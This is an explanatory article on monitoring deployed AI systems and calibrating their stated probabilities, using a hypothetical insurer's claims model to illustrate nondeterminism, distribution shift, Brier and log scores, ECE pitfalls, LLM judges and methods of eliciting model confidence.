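# Managing uncertainty in deployed AI systems: monitoring, updating and calibrated probabilities

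## Why deployed AI systems vary, and what operators can measure

A deployed AI system makes errors at a rate that changes over time. Managing this uncertainty means attaching a probability to each output, comparing the probabilities with what later proves true, and changing the system, or how far people rely on it, when the two don't match. Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades. With AI systems, this is the job of the operator, the organisation that runs a system for its users. Many operators rent their model from a provider, a company that hosts the model and serves it through an interface, and they cannot see the machines behind that interface.

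A hypothetical insurer uses a large language model to decide 1,000 claims a day. For each claim, the model gives a decision and a probability that the decision is right. The insurer learns whether it was right after 30 days, once the appeals and repair invoices are in. This later finding is the output's outcome label. Because 30 days is a long wait, staff also check a random audit sample of 50 claims each day, without waiting for the outcome labels.

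At any moment, some 30,000 decisions don't yet have settled answers, and staff have checked about 1,500 of them. If the model gets 90% of claims right, chance alone moves the accuracy measured in a single day's audit of 50 claims by about 4 percentage points in either direction (one standard error, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/50}$). A month of audits reduces that to about 0.8 points.

What the insurer most wants to check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the decisions to which the model gives 80%, 80% should prove right:

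$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

Calibration is measured over a group of decisions, so one wrong decision at 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model gets about one in five such decisions wrong. Calibration also depends on the claims the model handles, so a model that was well calibrated on March's claims may not be on June's.

### Random sampling

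If the insurer submits the same claim twice, it may get two different decisions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace such differences to several layers of a system, of which random sampling is the easiest to see. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

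$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-service system with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next step | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
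|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1, a customer who sends the same message repeatedly gets a flat denial about once in fifty tries. Each sampled token becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so an early difference can change the rest of the response. In a system that calls tools, that can lead to a different database query or refund.

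An operator might try to reduce variation by setting the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so software usually treats this setting as a special case and takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Not every operator has this option. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value.

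### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Identical requests often get different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a prompt asking about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model (Qwen3-235B) at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

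The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size determines how the software splits long sums across the processor. A different batch size can therefore change the order of addition and slightly alter the scores. When the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, this can swap them. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at the time, which the insurer can neither see nor control.

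A rival explanation is that outputs vary because the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab rejects it because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives bit-identical results 1,000 times in a row. The better-controlled evidence favours batching as the cause. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested a small model by running each text twice alone, then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs never differed. Batching changed the chosen token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the two highest scores were within 0.05 of each other. *Beyond Reproducibility* used batches of 2 to 16 prompts, with no solo run for comparison, so its data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

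Sixty-two in 32,640 is 0.19%, which sounds negligible. Over an answer of 300 tokens, though, a rate of 0.19% per token gives a better than 40% chance of at least one change, if the steps are independent. On school mathematics problems Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a model's answers differed somewhere between solo and batched runs. (Differed in wording, that is. Many such answers may still reach the same result.)

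The number format affects how much batching changes the output. In another run of the same test, batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16, a compact format common in deployed models, 45 in the more precise float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Tables in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also show token probabilities several times less stable in bfloat16 than in float16. Text length matters too. With texts of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no numerical disturbance at any batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed more than half of all steps. An operator who tested only at 512 tokens could therefore miss the problem.

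A model's token probabilities can vary between identical requests, as its words can. Fu and colleagues repeated identical requests 50 times on open models of up to 12 billion parameters and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities barely changed, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. Most of the variation was in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. If the insurer uses the probability of the word "approve" as its confidence, that figure will vary most on borderline claims, where a small change can alter the decision.

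Engineers can remove the batch effect. When He and colleagues replaced the server's low-level routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions came out identical. The change made the server slower. A test load that took 26 seconds on the standard server took 42 seconds on the improved deterministic one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely available serving program. An insurer that hosts its own model can therefore choose repeatability, while one that rents a model depends on what its provider offers.

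Repeatability helps staff reproduce a disputed decision or compare two versions of a system. It does not make the system more accurate, since a deterministic model can refuse the same valid claim every time.

### Wording, versions and incoming claims

Two policyholders can describe the same burst pipe differently. The model then receives different tokens and computes different scores, so it may reach different decisions. The insurer can measure this sensitivity by rewording the audited claims without changing their facts, resubmitting them, and counting how many decisions change. It should also resubmit some claims unaltered, because sampling alone can change a decision, and the insurer could mistake that for sensitivity to wording.

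The model also receives more than the claimant's words. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a system assembles its input from stored instructions, retrieved documents and live database results, any of which can change between two requests that look identical to the user.

The model itself also changes, so the same instruction can have different effects in different versions. According to Anthropic, requests that ran without a preliminary stage of reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 run with one by default on Opus 5, and visible answers are longer. Instructions to double-check the work, carried over from prompts for earlier models, now cause excessive checking. Those changes are documented, but in April 2026 users complained that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. Complaints don't measure a model's performance,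 so an operator who suspects an undisclosed change needs tests designed to find one.

The world changes even when a deployed model does not. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or calibrate a system and the cases it now receives. Here, $x$ is the contents of a claim file and $y$ is whether the claim is valid.

A shift in inputs changes $p(x)$, the mix of claims, but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every claim and is right on 95% of car claims and 70% of roof claims. With four car claims to each roof claim, overall accuracy is 90% and the model is calibrated. Then a hailstorm raises the share of roof claims to half. Accuracy drops to 82.5% while the model's confidence stays at 90%, even though its accuracy on each type of claim has not changed.

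A shift in outcome frequencies changes $p(y)$ but not the characteristics of valid or invalid claims. Suppose fraud rises from 2% to 6% of claims. By Bayes' rule, a file whose contents used to imply a 50% chance of fraud now implies about 76%, because the base rate is higher and the evidence is the same. A model that has learned the old base rate will underestimate the probability of fraud.

The most difficult case is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between inputs and outcomes, because the same evidence now means something different. For example, if the insurer stops covering damage from blocked gutters, a file that should have been approved last week should now be refused. The incoming files may look no different from before.

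Real events mix these kinds of change (a hailstorm also attracts claims for invented hail damage), but an operator can notice some kinds sooner than others. Staff can spot a change in the mix of claims the same day, without outcome labels, while a change in what counts as valid shows up only in labels. If nobody gives the model the new gutter clause, it will decide 30,000 claims before the first settled answers under that clause arrive, and until then the audit sample is the only evidence of error. Practitioners call such gradual or sudden change drift, and tests for it have to work within those limits.

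### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

More data would reduce some of the uncertainty about a claim, which statisticians call epistemic, but not the rest, which they call aleatoric. If the model's decisions on one type of claim are right 70% of the time, the insurer can estimate that share to within about 4.6 percentage points (one standard error) from 100 labelled cases, and to within about half a point from 10,000. But the next decision of that type still has a 30% chance of being wrong, however many cases the insurer has labelled.

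The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what information the insurer collects. A genuine theft claim and a staged one may read identically, and more files of the same sort will not tell them apart, but a police record might. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given what the file currently contains, and whether the uncertainty can be reduced often depends on the cost of collecting more information.

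Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty note that the numerical disturbance from batching is deterministic, since a batch of a given shape produces the same arithmetic every time. The disturbance is predictable for a provider who can see the batch, but it looks like noise to an operator who cannot. Distribution shift limits the value of more data, which reduces uncertainty only while the old cases resemble the new ones. For example, ten thousand labels from before the gutter clause help little with gutter claims after it.

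A rough distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is still useful because it helps the insurer decide what to do next. If the uncertainty is reducible, the insurer should label more claims of that type. Otherwise, the money is better spent on another piece of evidence or on a person to handle the claim.

### What practitioners report

There is no settled practice for any of this. Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, as AI 800-4 in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted statements from both into six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether a system still works as intended), operations (whether its infrastructure gives consistent service), human factors (how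 people interact with it), security (whether it resists attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows the rules), and large-scale impacts (how it affects society). The insurer's problem falls mostly under functionality, where Rao and colleagues found that practitioners were more troubled by how to monitor than by what to monitor.

They describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage. Attendees asked for performance baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review. They also lacked reliable answers to check outputs against. According to the literature, outcome labels in deployed systems are often late, expensive or never available, though the invented insurer has less trouble with this.

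Uncertainty in the monitoring results gets even less attention. One attendee said that measuring and recording it is extremely important and "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". This is a single remark taken from notes, and the report as a whole records what practitioners said without measuring how common each practice is. Without a margin of error, an operator who records "accuracy 86%" after a day of 50 audits cannot tell a decline from ordinary day-to-day variation.

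In a workable routine, the model gives a probability with each decision. Staff observe a few outcomes immediately through the audit and the rest after 30 days, then score the probabilities against them. If the probabilities are too high or too low, staff correct them, and if that is not enough, they update the system. They then repeat the process, because an updated system has no track record yet.

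## Scoring stated probabilities against outcomes

When outcome labels arrive, the insurer can check the model's probabilities with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Let $p$ be the stated probability that a decision is right, and let $y$ be 1 if it proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. Two common rules are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, and the logarithmic score:

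$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log} = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The insurer averages the penalties over many decisions, and a lower average is better. A decision with a stated probability of 98% receives a penalty of 0.0004 on the Brier score and 0.02 on the log score if it is right. If it is wrong, the penalties are 0.96 and 3.9. A Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit, and a single wrong decision with a stated probability of 100% makes the average infinite. An operator who uses the log score therefore has to cap stated probabilities a little below 100%.

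### Proper scoring rules

Both rules have a property that many plausible alternatives lack. Suppose the true chance that a decision is right is $q$. The expected Brier penalty for stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and the squared term is zero only when $p=q$. Stating anything other than the true probability therefore raises the expected penalty. The log score has the same property, because the slope of its expected penalty, $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p=q$. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call a rule proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other stated probability gives an equally low one.

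The absolute difference $|p-y|$ is not a proper scoring rule. If a decision has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1.00 gives only 0.30. An insurer that tuned its model on this measure would get a model that gave a probability of 1.00 to every decision more likely right than wrong. Counting errors is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% the stated probability falls, so 51% and 99% score the same.

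### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose the model gives only two probabilities on a particular day, and all 1,000 outcome labels are now in:

| Stated probability | Claims | Right | Share right | Errors implied | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 800 | 760 | 95% | 16 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 60 | 60 |

The average Brier score is 0.08072. That number alone doesn't tell the insurer whether the probabilities are badly calibrated or the claims are hard to decide. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts. With $n_k$ claims at stated probability $p_k$, of which a share $\bar y_k$ prove right, and an overall share $\bar y$ among all $n$ claims:

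$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better. Here it is $0.8\times0.03^2=0.00072$, all from the confident group. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in their outcomes, and higher is better. Overall accuracy is 90%, so resolution is $0.8\times0.05^2+0.2\times0.20^2=0.010$. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is $0.9\times0.1=0.090$.

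Uncertainty is also the score of the simplest rival forecast, which states the base rate of 90% for every claim. A skill score measures the improvement on that rival:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{0.08072}{0.090}\approx 10\%$$

A skill of zero means the model's probabilities predict outcomes no better than the base rate does, and a negative skill means the insurer would do better to ignore them. The model's skill of 10% is modest, and perfect recalibration would raise it only to about 11%. Most of the remaining penalty arises because the probabilities don't separate right decisions from wrong ones well enough.

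Machine-learning papers more often report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,|p_k-\bar y_k|=0.8\times0.03+0.2\times0=0.024$$

The confident group contains 40 errors, two and a half times the 16 implied by the stated probabilities, and staff have the least reason to check claims in this group. An operator who reads only the ECE would miss this, because an average gap of 2.4 percentage points looks small.

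The miscalibration also has little effect on the Brier score, where it cancels about 7% of what the model gains through resolution. On the log score it cancels about 30%, because the log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The model's log score is 0.294, compared with 0.325 for the base rate and 0.281 for the same model with 0.98 corrected to 0.95. An insurer mainly worried about confident errors should therefore also check the log score, or just the last two columns of the table.

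### Reliability diagrams and the faults of ECE

A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that were correct against their stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The insurer's diagram has one point on the diagonal, at a stated probability of 0.70, and one slightly below it, at 0.98.

The diagram is easy to draw when a model states only two values. When a model gives 0.913 to one claim and 0.927 to the next, its probabilities need to be grouped first, usually into bins of equal width. The choice of bins affects the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For the same answers and confidences, the ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. (Their text puts the difference between 10 and 20 bins at about 13%, but the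 figures in their table differ by 24%.) With 10 bins that each held the same number of answers, the ECE dropped to 0.051. So two developers can publish quite different figures for equally calibrated models, and readers can't compare those figures without knowing the bins.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. Before the hailstorm, the model that gave every claim 90% had an ECE of zero, though it was underconfident by 5 points on car claims and overconfident by 20 on roof claims. The insurer can detect these errors only by scoring claim types separately. Calibration is also worth checking by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports much worse calibration in other languages than in English for two open models, Llama 3 and Aya, at every number of bins tried.

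The 90% model assigns every claim the base rate, so its probabilities don't help in choosing which claims to check, yet its ECE is perfect. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that a classifier can ignore its inputs entirely and still reach an ECE of zero. The Brier score penalizes the 90% model for having zero resolution, giving it 0.090, which is worse than the slightly overconfident model's 0.08072.

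ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on clean labels had an ECE of 7.0% and were overconfident by 6.6 points on average. A model trained with 10% of the labels randomly wrong, the only run at that noise level, had an ECE of 6.4%, but its confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy. An operator comparing the two ECEs would see little difference, though the models trained on clean labels need their probabilities lowered and the one trained on noisy labels needs them raised.

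The Brier score can also mislead if nobody compares it with the base rate. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.196. Its Chinese answers were mostly wrong, which made a low Brier score easier to get because outcomes that are nearly all the same are easy to predict. If a test has four options and a model does no better than chance, always stating its actual accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.1875 or less. That is better than 0.196, so a skill score would have been negative.

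### Diagrams without arbitrary bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-picked bins with a method called CORP. It assumes that the share of right answers does not fall as the stated probability rises, and uses isotonic regression to find the best-fitting curve under that one constraint. Suppose five claims have stated probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The outcome drops from 1 to 0 between the second and third claims, so the algorithm pools those two and assigns each their average, 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never falls, so the algorithm stops. With more data, the pooled groups become the bins, and two analysts with the same data get the same diagram.

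The test case was 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in 2016. For one of four forecasting methods, the ordinary reliability diagram changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. The same technique splits any proper score exactly into miscalibration, discrimination (the counterpart of resolution) and uncertainty, while Murphy's formula is exact only if the forecasts take a limited set of values. The European weather centre's ensemble, a set of 52 model runs, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Its discrimination between wet and dry days improved the score by 0.044, but miscalibration worsened it by 0.066. A forecaster who looked only at the total might discard an ensemble that mainly needed recalibration.

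The 0.066 is probably somewhat too high. CORP fits its curve to the same outcomes it then scores, and its miscalibration figure can never be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. To account for chance, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw bands around the diagonal. They simulate outcomes as if every stated probability were correct, redraw the curve each time, and mark the range where most of the curves fall. If the real curve leaves the band, that is evidence of miscalibration. The bands assume that cases are independent, but after a hailstorm the probabilities for hundreds of similar roof claims can be wrong for the same reason. CORP also doesn't prevent errors in different subgroups from canceling out, so car and roof claims still need separate diagrams.

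### How many labels a calibration check needs

The confident group's accuracy is 3 points below its stated probability. With 800 labels, the standard error of its measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/800}$, or 0.8 points, so the gap is about four standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. But those labels take 30 days to arrive. One day's audit of 50 claims includes about 40 from the confident group, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points, larger than the gap.

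In a sample of 40, the overconfident model makes two errors on average, where a calibrated one would make 0.8. The insurer can't judge calibration from one day's audit, because a calibrated model would still make two or more errors on about one day in five, and the overconfident model would make none on about one day in eight. It can pool audits from several days if neither the model nor the mix of claims has changed over that time. Twenty days of audits supply 800 labels for confident predictions, ten days before the outcome labels for the first of those days arrive.

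Small samples also push ECE upwards. Chance moves each group's measured accuracy above or below its true value, and these errors add up instead of cancelling because ECE sums absolute gaps. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins each time, and found that ECE consistently indicated substantial miscalibration. If the insurer audited 50 claims, a perfectly calibrated model that stated 0.98 for 40 of them and 0.70 for the other 10 would show an average ECE of about 0.037, which is higher than the overconfident model's true ECE of 0.024.

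Roelofs and colleagues got less biased estimates from bins with equal numbers of cases. They also recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias or setting the number of bins adaptively, using as many as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Subtraction worked better for perfectly calibrated models and adaptive bins for miscalibrated ones. When they used ECE to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten models, they picked correctly for three models with the standard version and seven with the adaptive version.

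### When a person or a model must judge the answer

Suppose the model also writes letters explaining claim decisions and states a probability that each letter is accurate. The letters don't get outcome labels as the decisions eventually do, so somebody has to read each letter to decide whether it is accurate. Many operators would give that job to a second language model, known as an LLM judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge by two rates. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average accept a share

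$$(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0)$$

For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, this overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above. Suppose the letters have the same stated probabilities and true accuracy as the claims:

| Stated probability | Truly accurate | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 95% | 87% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 72% |

The confident letters now look overconfident by 11 points instead of 3, and the measured ECE is 0.092, nearly four times the true value. The two groups also look more alike than they are, so measured resolution drops. A better judge, right 95% of the time on both kinds of letter, would still show a 7.5-point gap in the confident group. When nearly all the letters are accurate, even a small share wrongly rejected by the judge outweighs the errors the insurer wants to count.

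Judging more letters doesn't reduce the distortion. If the insurer knows the two rates, it can solve the formula for $\theta$, which gives $(0.87-0.30)/0.60 = 95\%$. To estimate the rates, people must label some letters that the judge has also assessed. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, it takes about 200 such labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited judged answers. An interval of about 10 points would be far too wide to detect a 3-point gap.

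Human reviewers make errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when reviewers' labels are used to measure a judge's error rates, the reviewers' mistakes carry over into those rates. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write that taking a majority vote among several reviewers does not generally remove the bias. They can estimate each reviewer's error rates without true labels from the pattern of agreement among three or more reviewers, but only if the reviewers err independently. They also ran a test on a standard image collection, using three people's labels for each picture, reduced to animal or vehicle. Adjusting a model's probabilities to fit the reviewers' average answers improved its measured calibration but worsened its calibration against the reference labels.

 

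These corrections assume that a judge errs equally often on easy and hard cases. If the judge makes more mistakes on long or unusual letters, which may also have low stated confidence, the formula no longer holds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists error rates that vary with the input as a problem for future work.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports that grading errors biased published benchmarks of confidence methods. The benchmarks used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random grading errors don't favour any method on this measure, but errors that correlate with confidence favour some methods over others. Some confidence methods multiply token probabilities, so longer answers get lower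 confidence. Some automatic graders, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, also mark long answers down. With these graders, answer length alone looked like a competitive measure of uncertainty, but with LLM judges it ranked last.

LLM judges agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using them after checking them against human judgments on each new task. They warn against using the same model to state the confidence and judge the answer, because its errors in the two may coincide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that when two models are compared, a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit the other's. The insurer could then mistake the judge's bias toward one model's letters for a difference in accuracy.

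### The case for reporting calibration everywhere

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, and that reviewers should treat a missing score as a methodological flaw. They looked at public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration, though they offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include calibration, but reports on later releases did not.

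Proponents of adding a calibration column to results tables argue mainly that it would take little work. A calibration score requires a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions already produce the verdict, and a developer can get the confidence figure from token probabilities or by asking the model. Proponents also argue that leaving the column out gives developers no reason to preserve calibration when they train for accuracy.

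There is a good case for adding the column to those benchmarks, but it would need careful design. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that of two models with 90% accuracy, the one whose confidence tracks correctness is more useful because it flags its errors. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that, because a model with 90% accuracy that states 90% every time is calibrated but flags nothing. The two models therefore differ largely in resolution. A column of ECEs would reward the uninformative model, but a Brier score reported with its skill over the base rate would not. Readers would also need the number of cases, any bins used, and the source of the confidence figure, since a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ in calibration.

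The paper is a position paper with no new experiments. It leaves open-ended text as an unsolved problem because there is no agreed definition of "the answer" or "its confidence" for such text. A published score would also measure performance on the benchmark's questions rather than on the insurer's claims. It could help the insurer choose between models, but the insurer can only establish with its own labels whether answers given 98% confidence on burst-pipe claims are right 98% of the time.

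## Getting a confidence figure out of a language model

Scoring requires a probability for each decision, but a language model by itself produces probabilities only for the next token. To estimate the chance that a claim decision is right, the insurer can read the token probabilities directly, ask the model for a number, compare several answers to the same claim, or train a separate program to predict errors. These methods differ a lot in cost and can give very different figures for the same claim.

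### Wordings, meanings and facts

Suppose the model has to name the cause of some water damage, and the insurer can see the probability of every answer it might write:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 35% |
| A pipe burst | 25% |
| Pipe failure | 15% |
| Roof leak | 25% |

The most likely wording has a probability of only 35%, but the three answers that give the pipe as the cause add up to 75%. An insurer that used the 35% figure would underestimate the model's confidence, because the model divides the probability among paraphrases. Longer answers make this problem worse. If every token in a 30-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 21%, even if every alternative means the same thing.

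The 75% is still only the chance that the model will name the pipe as the cause. The model is calibrated if the pipe really is the cause in 75% of such cases. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of a large body of text, are remarkably well calibrated even though they weren't trained to be. The proposed explanation is that next-token training minimizes the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. If a base model gave some answers more often than they were right, moving probability away from them would lower its score, and training should already have made that adjustment. This argument requires that the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among meanings. That is harder with step-by-step reasoning, because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't worked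 through yet, and the paper finds that such reasoning does break the calibration.

### Token probabilities

Reading token probabilities needs the least extra computation of any method, because the model calculates them anyway. For a choice between "approve" and "refuse", an insurer takes the probabilities of the two words when the model writes its decision and rescales them to add up to 1. For longer text, the usual figure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes most of the penalty that long text gets when the probabilities are simply multiplied together.

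Not every provider makes these numbers available. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could get none from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek. GPT-4o returned only the five most likely tokens at each position.

Reasoning causes a second problem: the token probability of the final answer mostly measures whether the model repeats its own conclusion. If the reasoning ends with "so the insurer should approve this claim", the next "approve" is almost certain, however bad the reasoning was. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared several methods of estimating confidence on nine open reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The table averages the results over 36 combinations of model and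 question set. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

| Source of the confidence figure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Number stated by the model | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
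| Predictor trained on agreement | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Predictor trained on known outcomes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Using only the tokens of the final answer gave the worst calibration of all, which fits the copying explanation.

### Asking the model for a number

The insurer can also prompt the model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the decision is right. This works with any rented model and adds only a few tokens if the number comes with the answer. Zollo and colleagues asked for it in a second full response, which roughly doubles the cost, and chose the best of ten prompts. The numbers were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.135 on mathematics and 0.401 on general questions.

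Those were fairly small models. Michael and colleagues tested 11 popular models, including several large commercial ones, in a preregistered study, meaning they published their analysis plan in advance. Five were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4). The other six, which the researchers call chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

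The results per question set are more informative than that average. These are means over the 11 models, worked out from the study's per-model results:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 59% | 84% |
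| LifeEval | Guessing age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, about half of them false | 1,790 | 52% | 69% |

(Weighted by number of questions, these figures give 81% confidence and 72% accuracy rather than 88% and 79%. The gap is 9 points either way, so the headline figures probably rest on some other weighting.)

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have found it in people since the 1970s. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because confidence that stays between 80% and 90% while accuracy ranges from 50% to 96% will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The logic puzzles show the effect most clearly. Four models solved about 96% of them, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45% but stated average confidences of 64% to 90%. The exact figures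 should be treated with some caution, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered in a readable format, which cut this set from 230 puzzles to 86.

LifeEval is designed to vary only the difficulty of the task. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability, so luck doesn't affect the scoring. The models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

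Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models here, with a mean ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. All but one of the 11 models guessed almost as well as the life tables allow, so the difference comes from the confidence figures. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of answers, which limits how finely their figures can distinguish claims.

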